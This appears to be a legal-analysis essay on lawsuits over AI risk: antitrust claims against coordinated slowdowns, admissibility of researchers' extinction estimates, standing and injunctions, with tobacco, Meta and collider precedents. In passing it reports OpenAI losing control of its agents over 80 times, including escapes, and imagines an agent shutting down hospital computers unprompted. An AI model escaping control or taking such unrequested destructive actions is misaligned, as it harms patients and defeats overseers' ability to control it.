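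According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

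The plaintiffs do not deny the danger, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. They object to rivals agreeing to restrict competition, but accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

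The developers' best defence is probably that they never made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than parallel conduct to suggest an illegal agreement. Four executives could support the same idea without promising each other anything. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result.

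If the companies did make an agreement, good intentions might not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. A developer could try to distinguish a narrow safety standard from a ban on bidding, but an agreement to release weaker models, and to release them later, than the companies would under competition looks similar to that ban.

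Amodei had recognised the problem in the essay, saying that it would help if the government mediated discussions between the laboratories or at least enabled them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits. A developer that slowed down to comply with such an order would not need an agreement with its rivals.

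## What a company's warning proves in court, and whether using it discourages warnings

To use a developer's warning in court, a plaintiff has to persuade a judge to admit it as evidence and then show that it proves something the case depends on. Evan Hubinger's post of September 2026 is a good test of both steps, because he leads alignment science at Anthropic and was writing about his own field. According to The Next Web, he began with "we really do earnestly believe" but switched to "I personally think" when he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Anthropic would call the figure a private opinion, and a plaintiff would answer that "we" meant the company, or at least its researchers.

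### Whether the post counts as Anthropic's statement

Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. But a plaintiff can use a defendant's own statements against it. Federal Rule 801(d)(2) extends this to anything an employee said "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed".

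Many older American cases admitted an employee's statement against an employer only if the employer had authorised the employee to speak for it. The textbook chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and apologises for having been drinking. Under the old approach, the trucking company could keep the apology out of court because it had never given the driver that authority. The federal rule doesn't require authorisation. Hubinger was an Anthropic employee writing about the subject he works on, so a federal judge would probably admit his post against the company even if nobody there had approved it. For the same reason, Samuel Marks's remark that he was posting in a personal capacity would probably not keep his post out.

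Anthropic could not exclude the post merely because nobody knows the odds of extinction. In the leading case, a wolf's keeper reported that the animal had bitten a child, although he had not seen it happen. A federal appeals court held in 1978 that an employee's statement is admissible against the employer even if the employee had no personal knowledge of the facts, according to LexPlug's *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center, Inc*.

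The nonprofits' suit, the California Attorney General's suit and the coordinated ChatGPT cases are all in California's state courts, where the rule is narrower than the federal one. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1222* requires the speaker to be someone "authorized by the party to make a statement or statements for him". The California Law Revision Commission's *Comparison of Evidence Code with Federal Rules* (2003) recounts that the commission proposed something closer to the federal rule in 1962 but dropped it after a State Bar committee objected that employees' unauthorised remarks are often damaging and may rest on "faulty knowledge". The commission's staff added in 2003 that people write carelessly in workplace email, but that excluding such messages might make corporate wrongdoing harder to uncover.

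California's judges have since reduced the difference. In *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022), a couple sued over a truck with a faulty engine and used Ford's internal emails against it. The California Court of Appeal explained that a very senior title can be enough by itself to make an employee's statement the company's own admission, and that a more junior employee's statement can count if it fell within that person's actual duties. The court treated emails from the director whose job was to resolve the engine's problems as Ford's admissions, but not a purchasing manager's complaint that the launch was "not going well", because the couple had proved only the manager's job title.

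The plaintiffs would therefore need evidence of what Hubinger does at Anthropic. His X profile would not be enough, because an employee's out-of-court description of his job cannot establish his authority. They could probably prove that his work includes explaining the state of Anthropic's alignment research, but it would be harder to prove that it includes forecasting human extinction. So his less quoted statement, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, is more likely to be admitted. It is also better evidence, because it describes the company's own work, which he is well placed to know about.

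Other well-known warnings raise different problems. The table gives the likely result if a plaintiff offers each one to prove that its contents are true.

| Statement | Federal rule | California rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 25% figure | Admissible against Anthropic | Admissible, since he runs the company |
| Anthropic's prospectus | Admissible against Anthropic | Admissible against Anthropic |
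| Hubinger's post | Probably admissible against Anthropic | Uncertain without proof of his duties |
| Coxon's resignation post | Doubtful, since the rule does not cover former employees | Doubtful |
| Altman's remarks of February and June 2015 | Admissible against Altman, but probably not against OpenAI, which did not yet exist | Same |

Florida's evidence code follows the federal rule on employees' statements. Because the state is suing Altman personally, it can use his 2015 remarks against him, but it would need another legal basis to use them against the company.

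An admission also counts only against the party responsible for it. In a suit against five developers, Hubinger's post would not be an admission by Google or Meta, although it could help to show that they had heard about the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits suing will also have to prove that the executives said what they quote. The plaintiffs cite news reports for Amodei's figure, for Musk's remarks and even for DeepMind's paper. A news report is hearsay, so at trial they would need recordings, the original paper or the companies' agreement that the quotations are accurate, which should be easy to get for public statements.

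The hearsay rule matters less if a plaintiff only wants to prove what people at the company believed. The *Bowser* court held that emails that didn't qualify as admissions could still be used to show that Ford's employees knew of the engine's problems, and that this knowledge counted as Ford's. By the same reasoning, a California judge who refused to treat Hubinger's post as Anthropic's statement could still admit it to show his state of mind. That would be enough for many injured plaintiffs, who need to prove knowledge, but not for the nonprofits, who need to prove that the danger is real.

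### Stuart Russell and the limits on talk of extinction

A judge can exclude an otherwise admissible statement if jurors might react to it too strongly. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 allows exclusion only when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs the statement's value as evidence. Section 352 of California's Evidence Code is nearly the same.

Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to decide how much the jury should hear about human extinction. Musk accused Altman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. SecurityWeek reports that Gonzalez Rogers warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, although Musk did say that AI might one day kill everyone.

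Musk's lawyers wanted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to tell the jury more about the risk of human extinction from AI. On 30 April one of the lawyers, Steven Molo, told the judge, "This is a real risk, we all could die." She replied that Musk was himself running a company in the same field, and that many people would not want him in charge of humanity's future either. "But it doesn't matter," she added, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. She did not let Russell testify about extinction.

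Russell testified on 4 May. He told the jury about cybersecurity threats, misaligned systems and the winner-take-all race to build AGI, which he said was in tension with safety, according to AI Chief's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* points out that none of this showed that OpenAI had broken a specific promise.

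Despite the ruling, courts may still admit evidence about extinction in some AI cases. Musk's claim was about a company's structure, so the jury could decide it without knowing how dangerous AI is. The same is largely true when a family sues over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, and a judge might well exclude Hubinger's figure from that trial too. In the nonprofits' case, however, the danger is the main issue. Prejudice should also matter less there, since a judge decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law without a jury.

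Hubinger's 10% figure may be harder to admit than the rest of the post. In pre-trial testimony in December 2025, a lawyer asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. Russell said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work", and that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from (PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reproduces the exchange). He thought people would accept a risk of about one in 100 million per year. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is roughly 1% a year, a million times higher. Even if Hubinger overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still be a thousand times greater than Russell thinks people would accept.

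That comparison is powerful for a plaintiff, but the limit of one in 100 million is Russell's proposal, not a legal standard. An expert would also have trouble defending the 10%. In *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude speculative expert opinions. A defendant's own statement doesn't have to pass that test, so a plaintiff might use Hubinger's post to give jurors a number that an expert would struggle to justify. A judge could prevent this by admitting Hubinger's words about the danger but excluding the percentage.

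### What the post would prove

Suppose one of Anthropic's agents shuts down a hospital's computers without being told to, and a patient dies. Hubinger's post would help the family prove that the company took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and should therefore have expected some accidents of this kind. If Anthropic had skipped an obvious precaution, the post would also support a claim that it consciously disregarded the danger. But the post would not identify a flaw in the agent or show that a missing safeguard would have saved the patient. The family would need test results, logs and expert witnesses for that.

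Narrower publications are more useful as evidence. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) discusses a suit in which Nippon Life, an insurer, accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT practise law without a licence. OpenAI has published research on why its models state false information confidently. Such research makes it hard to claim that bad legal advice was unforeseeable, because the company described the same kind of failure that allegedly caused the harm.

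The same article cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that developers have almost no insight into why a model gives a particular answer. If this is right, the article argues, developers cannot claim that such failures were unpredictable. That goes too far, because a company that knows its model is unpredictable should expect surprises and limit what the model can do, but this does not mean that it foresaw every injury. However, Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may regard even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

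### Internal research in the Meta trials

Two verdicts against Meta in March 2026 show how much specific evidence can accomplish in court. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about safety and failing to protect minors from sexual predators, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026), and Meta had to pay $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing platforms that addicted a young woman and harmed her mental health. Stanford Law School puts that award at $6 million, half of it punitive damages.

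For years, Meta had employed researchers to survey teenagers about harmful experiences on Instagram and to study how Facebook affected its users' wellbeing. Eberly reports in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that jurors in the two cases saw many of the company's emails, presentations and research findings. The New Mexico jurors also learned that the company had disregarded warnings from employees. This material let the plaintiffs compare Meta's public statements with its own staff's findings.

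Meta's research was about a product already in use and the kind of injuries the plaintiffs described, while Hubinger's post is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times is much closer to Meta's research, as are any internal messages about the earlier escapes that it "ignored or missed". Lawyers seeking the same result against an AI developer should therefore spend more time on test reports than on speeches.

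The verdicts may be overturned, since Meta and YouTube have both said they will appeal, according to Futurism. But Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) says companies are already paying more attention to children's safety, particularly age checks, and counts more than 1,000 similar complaints.

### Candour and opinion as defences

A developer can try to present its warnings as proof of honesty. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect lawyers to argue that the laboratories often spoke about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. The hearsay rules make this slightly harder. According to teaching notes from Indiana University Maurer School of Law, a party cannot use the rule on opposing parties' statements to introduce its own statements, so Anthropic could not simply read out its old blog posts to prove that it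 had been careful. It would have to call witnesses such as Amodei, whom the plaintiff could then cross-examine.

The company could, however, supply context, because when one side quotes part of a statement, the other can usually introduce whatever else is needed to understand it. Jurors who heard Hubinger's 10% estimate would probably also hear that he thinks Anthropic "is trying its best" and considers the risk from current models low.

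A company's public warnings are a good defence against a claim that it hid a danger, but a poor one against a claim that it ran a test carelessly, because describing a danger does not reduce it. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used Altman's interviews to protect itself.

Calling the figure an opinion would help against a fraud claim, because an honest opinion is not a lie even if it turns out to be wrong. But it would not help when a plaintiff offers the post to prove what Hubinger believed, because his opinion is what the plaintiff is trying to show.

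### Advocacy and the First Amendment

The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were asking governments to treat the risk as a priority. The First Amendment protects this kind of advocacy, so a court could not punish anyone for signing. But a court might still allow the signature as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent, provided they follow the ordinary rules of evidence.

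The developers might also invoke California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a judge dismiss a weak claim early if it arises from the defendant's protected speech. In *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that the law applies only when the speech is the alleged wrong, not when it is just evidence of one. The nonprofits object to the companies building dangerous AI, not talking about it, so this defence would probably fail against most of their case.

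A constitutional defense is more promising against claims that attack the speech directly. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that subscribers are suing the developers for allegedly agreeing in public to "pace the frontier". Competitors have broad constitutional protection when they jointly ask the government to regulate them, but much less when they make an agreement among themselves, even if they announce it publicly.

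### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the warnings are a business strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from present problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only the companies themselves can control what they have built. He points out that Musk, who was launching his own AI company at the time, and others called in March 2023 for a pause on training new models and then did not pause.

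A developer could use this argument by telling a jury that its executives were exaggerating to impress customers. If jurors believed it, prosecutors in a criminal case would find it harder to prove recklessness, because someone who did not believe in a danger did not consciously disregard it. The argument would be less useful in a negligence case, where the test is objective. It would also be risky, because the company would be admitting that its leaders had misled the public about a matter of life and death, and jurors might stop believing its other witnesses. Anthropic would have a particular problem, because it has repeated the warning in a prospectus that securities law requires to be accurate.

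The theory also fits some speakers better than others. Executives may gain from making their products sound powerful, and Kayser-Bril is right that their conduct has often not matched their words. But he offers little direct evidence of what they intended, and the warnings of September 2026 are hard to explain as salesmanship. Coxon gave up equity that would have vested two months later. Hubinger's reply came weeks before the company asked the public to buy its shares, and Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, describes it as something "no public relations team would have signed off on".

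### The comparison with tobacco

Tobacco companies, by contrast, denied or minimised the dangers of smoking for decades. Kayser-Bril describes how American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss research that threatened their business, and decided to keep asking for more evidence. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal judge found that the leading companies had committed fraud by lying to the public about the dangers of smoking.

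An AI developer that announces a danger is much harder to accuse of fraudulently hiding it. It can still commit fraud by exaggerating its precautions, as California alleges OpenAI did. The developer also loses a defence that tobacco companies relied on for years, that nobody had proved the danger. Plaintiffs' lawyers needed leaked documents and long court battles to learn what cigarette makers knew, whereas Altman's 2015 remarks are public.

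The tobacco companies, however, knew that smoking was already killing their customers, and scientists could count the deaths. Hubinger and Amodei are estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The internal tobacco documents were therefore much stronger evidence of the danger itself than any executive's p(doom).

Warnings eventually helped cigarette makers in court. Congress required health warnings on packs from 1966. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a later version of that law blocked smokers' claims that companies should have given better warnings in their advertising after 1969. The trial jury had found the smoker, Rose Cipollone, 80% responsible for her illness because she kept smoking despite the risks. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a customer who ignored a clear warning about a specific danger, but not against the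 rest of humanity, who could not avoid the danger by cancelling a subscription.

### Whether liability would silence the companies

If a company's warnings help plaintiffs, its lawyers have a reason to discourage such warnings. VandeHei and Allen write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the most honest companies create the most evidence against themselves. They expect general counsels to push hard for more cautious language.

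Companies might also stop looking for dangers. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, notes that Meta hired social scientists partly to show it was serious about understanding its effects on users, but their work then became a liability. According to Eberly, concern about this began in 2021, when former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked some of the company's internal findings. Researchers now worry that AI companies will study technical questions about their models and neglect how the models affect people, especially children.

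The claim that using warnings in court will discourage them is still mostly a prediction. The most alarming statements by serving AI researchers came about six months after the Meta verdicts, and Anthropic filed its prospectus a month after that. In November, OpenAI published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise, even though at least ten states were suing it. But California complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all 80 losses of control, as one would expect from a company worried about lawsuits. People outside the companies also can't tell how many studies the companies decided not to do.

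Companies also had reasons to keep employees quiet before the recent lawsuits. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to cancel departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Protecting a company's warnings from use in court would not remove that kind of pressure.

Whether a company gains by staying ignorant depends on how often ignorance works as a defence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm. A study costing $1 million would find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $20 million. The expected cost of studying the model and fixing any flaw is

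$1 million + (0.2 × $20 million) = $5 million.

If the company does not look, and juries hold it liable for the harm half the time, it expects to pay

0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million = $10 million,

so the study is worth doing. But if juries accept ignorance as an excuse nine times out of ten, it expects to pay only $2 million and is better off not knowing. On these figures, the company has a financial reason to investigate as long as an ignorant developer would lose more than a quarter of the time.

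Courts can therefore reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as carelessness in its own right, which negligence law already allows. Strict liability for the harm would go further, because claiming ignorance would not help a developer, except perhaps to avoid punitive damages. A company's speeches also matter less when it is prosecuted or sued over concrete acts, such as running a hacking test in a badly secured sandbox.

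### Disclosure, whistleblowers and privilege

If the law requires a company to report its tests and incidents, its lawyers cannot protect it by advising it to keep quiet. SB 53 requires some of this reporting, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk discourages false reassurance. But a company cannot report the results of a test it never ran, so disclosure rules work best when they specify which tests a company must run.

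Whistleblower laws protect the people most likely to know when a report is incomplete. SB 53's protection against retaliation applies to reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, so it would not cover a post on X like Hubinger's.

Another option is a privilege, a rule that keeps safety research out of lawsuits. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 similarly bars plaintiffs from using safety improvements a company made after an accident to prove that it had been careless, partly because companies might otherwise delay those improvements. No equivalent rule protects warnings. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court refused to create a general privilege for companies that critically examine their own conduct, so the legislature would have to create one. Companies can send some research through their lawyers and claim attorney-client privilege, but that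 protects only communications with the lawyers, not the underlying facts.

Congress created a narrower privilege for road safety. Local governments had worried that the lists of dangerous roads they compiled to get federal money for improvements would help crash victims sue them. Congress barred plaintiffs from obtaining these lists or using them in court. The Supreme Court upheld the privilege in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), but explained that it did not protect records an agency had collected for other purposes, such as a sheriff's accident reports.

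An AI law could copy that distinction. It might protect a study of possible dangers that a developer sent to a regulator, while leaving incident logs and ordinary emails available to victims. A broader privilege would be hard to justify after the Meta trials, because it could have kept the company's research on teenagers from both juries. Even a narrow privilege should probably end if the developer finds a serious danger and does nothing, because plaintiffs most need the research in those cases.

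Such a privilege would do little for statements like Hubinger's, which are already public, but protecting them matters least because a general warning of extinction adds only modestly to a company's legal risk. A detailed internal study can decide a case, and engineers need such studies to make models safer. Legislators who worry about silencing the industry should therefore focus more on protecting internal research than public predictions.

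## Whether a court can act before the harm happens

The lawyers Law360 interviewed in September 2026 doubted that anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster before it happened. By then a federal judge had turned down one such plaintiff. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who lives in Hawaii, sued to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company demonstrated certain safety measures. He wrote in Scientific American that OpenAI itself had called for those measures. His complaint cited warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders.

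In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. The judge observed that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that using AI carries certain risks, but Hunt lacked standing, the stake in a dispute that a plaintiff must show before a court will hear the case. A developer's warning can show that it knew of a danger, but to have standing a plaintiff must show that the danger is imminent, that it threatens him personally and that a court order would reduce it.

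### Standing in the federal courts

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they feared that the US government would intercept their calls to people abroad. Some had paid to travel and meet their contacts in person instead. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to give plaintiffs standing to sue, and that they could not gain standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. In a footnote, it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough for standing.

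*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals and had sent the alerts to businesses in 1,853 cases. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 people could not recover damages merely because someone might have seen their files. But it said that a person may seek an injunction against a future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". The decision therefore rules out damages in federal court for existential danger alone, but leaves some room for a suit that seeks only an injunction.

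Hunt did not come close to meeting that test. He alleged that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs in Hawaii and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, which the judge called "a highly attenuated chain of possibilities". She also found that these dangers would affect him no differently from anyone else in the state, and that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. She quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California judge told people suing over AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

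A plaintiff who feared human extinction could avoid part of this problem by pleading the risk of his own death. The Supreme Court explained in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that each victim of a mass accident suffers a personal injury, however many other victims there are. Establishing the probability of his death would be harder. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, although the rule gave each person only about a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group could sue because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop the disease.

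That reasoning does not carry over to extinction. People develop cancer more or less independently, so if each member of a large group faces a tiny risk, it is nearly certain that someone will get it. With extinction, either every member dies or none does. If the risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that no member of the group will be harmed, however large the group is.

Hunt also failed to show that an order would help, since other companies with comparable AI systems could have kept operating in Hawaii. The four nonprofits have a better answer to this because they sued five developers.

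Inside Class Actions describes a privacy case over Google's Gemini in which the judge refused to consider an injunction because users faced no "real or immediate threat" and could turn the feature off. A plaintiff could not turn off a developer's superintelligence, but would still have to show that the threat was immediate.

After the judge let him try again, Hunt filed a new complaint and asked for a restraining order, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI replied that he was still describing potential future harms, and that an order against one company would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). There is no known report of how the request ended.

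### Lost money or property in California

The nonprofits avoided most of these obstacles by suing in state court, because the constitutional limits on federal courts do not bind California's judges. If the developers moved the case to federal court and then objected that the nonprofits lacked standing there, the federal judge would have to send it back rather than dismiss it.

The nonprofits still have to meet the Unfair Competition Law's own test of lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that a very small loss is enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that this could count as a loss, as long as the policy threatened the association's existing mission and the association had not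 spent the time preparing to sue.

This rule is much easier to meet than the federal one. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes. In California, a nonprofit can rely on money it has already spent, so it does not need to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before a judge will hear its case.

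The nonprofits will still need records showing what they spent, when and why. The Alliance for Secure AI should be able to connect the developers' work to its mission fairly easily. Heat Initiative, the children's safety group, has an obvious reason to spend money responding to chatbots, but a less obvious reason to spend it responding to recursive self-improvement. The case can continue if just one of the four meets the test.

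### What a judge needs before ordering someone to stop

A plaintiff with standing must still justify the injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The plaintiff must also show that it will probably win, that the balance of hardship favours it and that the order would serve the public interest. California's judges similarly weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial.

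In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), a California appeals court said that an injunction requires evidence of a realistic prospect that the defendant intends to commit the prohibited act, and that fear about the future is not enough. The nonprofits can easily show what the developers intend, since the developers openly plan to build more capable models. The parties will dispute whether building them is unlawful and how dangerous it is.

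Judges have occasionally stopped a dangerous activity before it hurt anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground would sink and the chemicals would escape. The state's supreme court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a court should require a lower probability of harm before it acts when the harm would be more severe.

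Ryan's principle is sensible, but it produces absurd results if there is no minimum probability. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the federal judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant an injunction before trial if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff is right, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose that a halt would cost the developers $1 trillion, and that if the plaintiffs are right, humanity will die out without one, a loss of $80 quadrillion. The plaintiffs would then win if they had more than about a 1-in-80,000 chance of being right. A judge who applied the formula this way would have to stop almost any experiment that somebody said might end the world.

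### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border that the European research organisation CERN switched on a few months later. They said its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also feared that a runaway reaction might turn the planet into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, or that a particle called a magnetic monopole might set off a different runaway reaction.

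CERN disputed the court's authority over it, so the case depended on the role of the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. Federal law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor found that the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. She held that this role was too small to be a major federal action and dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. She added that Congress had not passed the environmental law to let scientists continue their debate in federal court.

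Wagner appealed and lost on different grounds. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They added that even if it were, an American environmental study would not have prevented the harm, because CERN controlled the collider and Wagner had never properly served it with the lawsuit. A group of physicists that included two Nobel prize winners had also told the court that withdrawing the American money would not halt the project, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief. The ruling does not bind later courts. It came nearly five months after CERN had begun colliding protons at record energies, which would have been too late to prevent the harm if Wagner had been right.

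A German woman living in Zurich tried to stop the collider through her own government. Germany is a member of CERN, and its constitution obliges the state to protect human life. She wanted the government to press CERN to run the collider at lower energies until experiments had refuted the danger. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take up her complaint, but it set a standard far more favourable to such plaintiffs than the American one. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current science and technology must practically rule out a disaster of apocalyptic size.

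She lost partly because the court left it to the government to weigh competing scientific views, and the government had done so. Most physicists thought the danger impossible. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. The minority who disagreed claimed only that nobody had yet disproved their models.

According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges also found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about". Parts of her account relied on ideas that, as she herself said, nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The court held that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse these gaps, because otherwise anyone could block a research project by inventing a catastrophe to fit it.

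The collider's builders and funders denied that it was dangerous. The American agencies called the experiments completely safe, and CERN's safety review found "no basis for any concerns". AI developers have said nearly the opposite about their own field, which makes it much harder to dismiss a plaintiff's fear as an outsider's invention. The German court also contrasted the collider with nuclear reactors, where everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and disagreed only about whether engineers could control it. The AI dispute is closer to the one over reactors because both sides accept that there is a danger. But a reactor contains radioactive material that can be measured, while the superintelligence that Hubinger worries about does not exist yet.

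Even in Germany, a plaintiff would probably struggle to win a case against the state over AI. The constitutional court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing to protect people or has taken plainly inadequate steps, and the government could cite the EU's AI Act as a step it has taken. An American could not easily bring the same claim, because the US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not oblige the government to protect people from harm by private parties.

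### Johnson's method for doomsday cases

None of these courts examined the physics for itself. Johnson (2009) argued in *The Black Hole Case* that judges would need a principled way to decide such cases, because another was likely. He listed "artificially intelligent machines" among its possible causes. He thought the ordinary rules work badly, partly because every possible expert witness has a personal stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of dying.

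Johnson suggests that a judge examine the reliability of the people and the work behind a safety claim. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have been mistaken, credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence had affected them. A judge can investigate much of this without resolving the scientific dispute.

A simple calculation shows why such questions matter. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, but one calculation in 1,000 of this kind contains a serious error. If the true risk in those cases is 1 in 10,000, the possibility of error adds

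0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million. That is 100 times the risk the scientists reported, so a judge would learn more by checking how carefully they had worked than by studying their final figure.

Johnson's questions would probably help the plaintiffs more in an AI case than they would have in the collider case. Physicists had a well-tested theory that predicted safety, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. OpenAI's repeated losses of control are evidence of possible neglect. Bias is more complicated. CERN's reassurance came from people who wanted the collider to run, while a developer's warning usually goes against its financial interest. But a judge would also have to consider critics' claim that the warnings are marketing. Developers' assurances that current models are safe would deserve the same suspicion as CERN's.

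### The Peruvian farmer and the 1% risk

A German appeals court has since quantified a danger that it considered too remote. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Peru, owns a house below a glacial lake that is growing as the climate warms. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for about €17,000 towards flood protection, a sum based on RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. He relied on a German rule that lets property owners demand protection from an "imminent interference" and requires the person responsible to pay even if they are not at fault (CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*).

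On 28 May 2025 the court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate risks in another country, but it dismissed the claim on the facts (C2LI, 2025). The court's experts put the chance of floodwater reaching the claimant's house within 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low. The water would also have been only a few centimetres deep, so it would have done little damage, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025).

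Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction, roughly 1% a year, looks far higher than the flood risk, which was only about 0.03% a year. Amodei's 25% is higher still. A plaintiff might argue that if 1% was too low for a court, these figures must be high enough.

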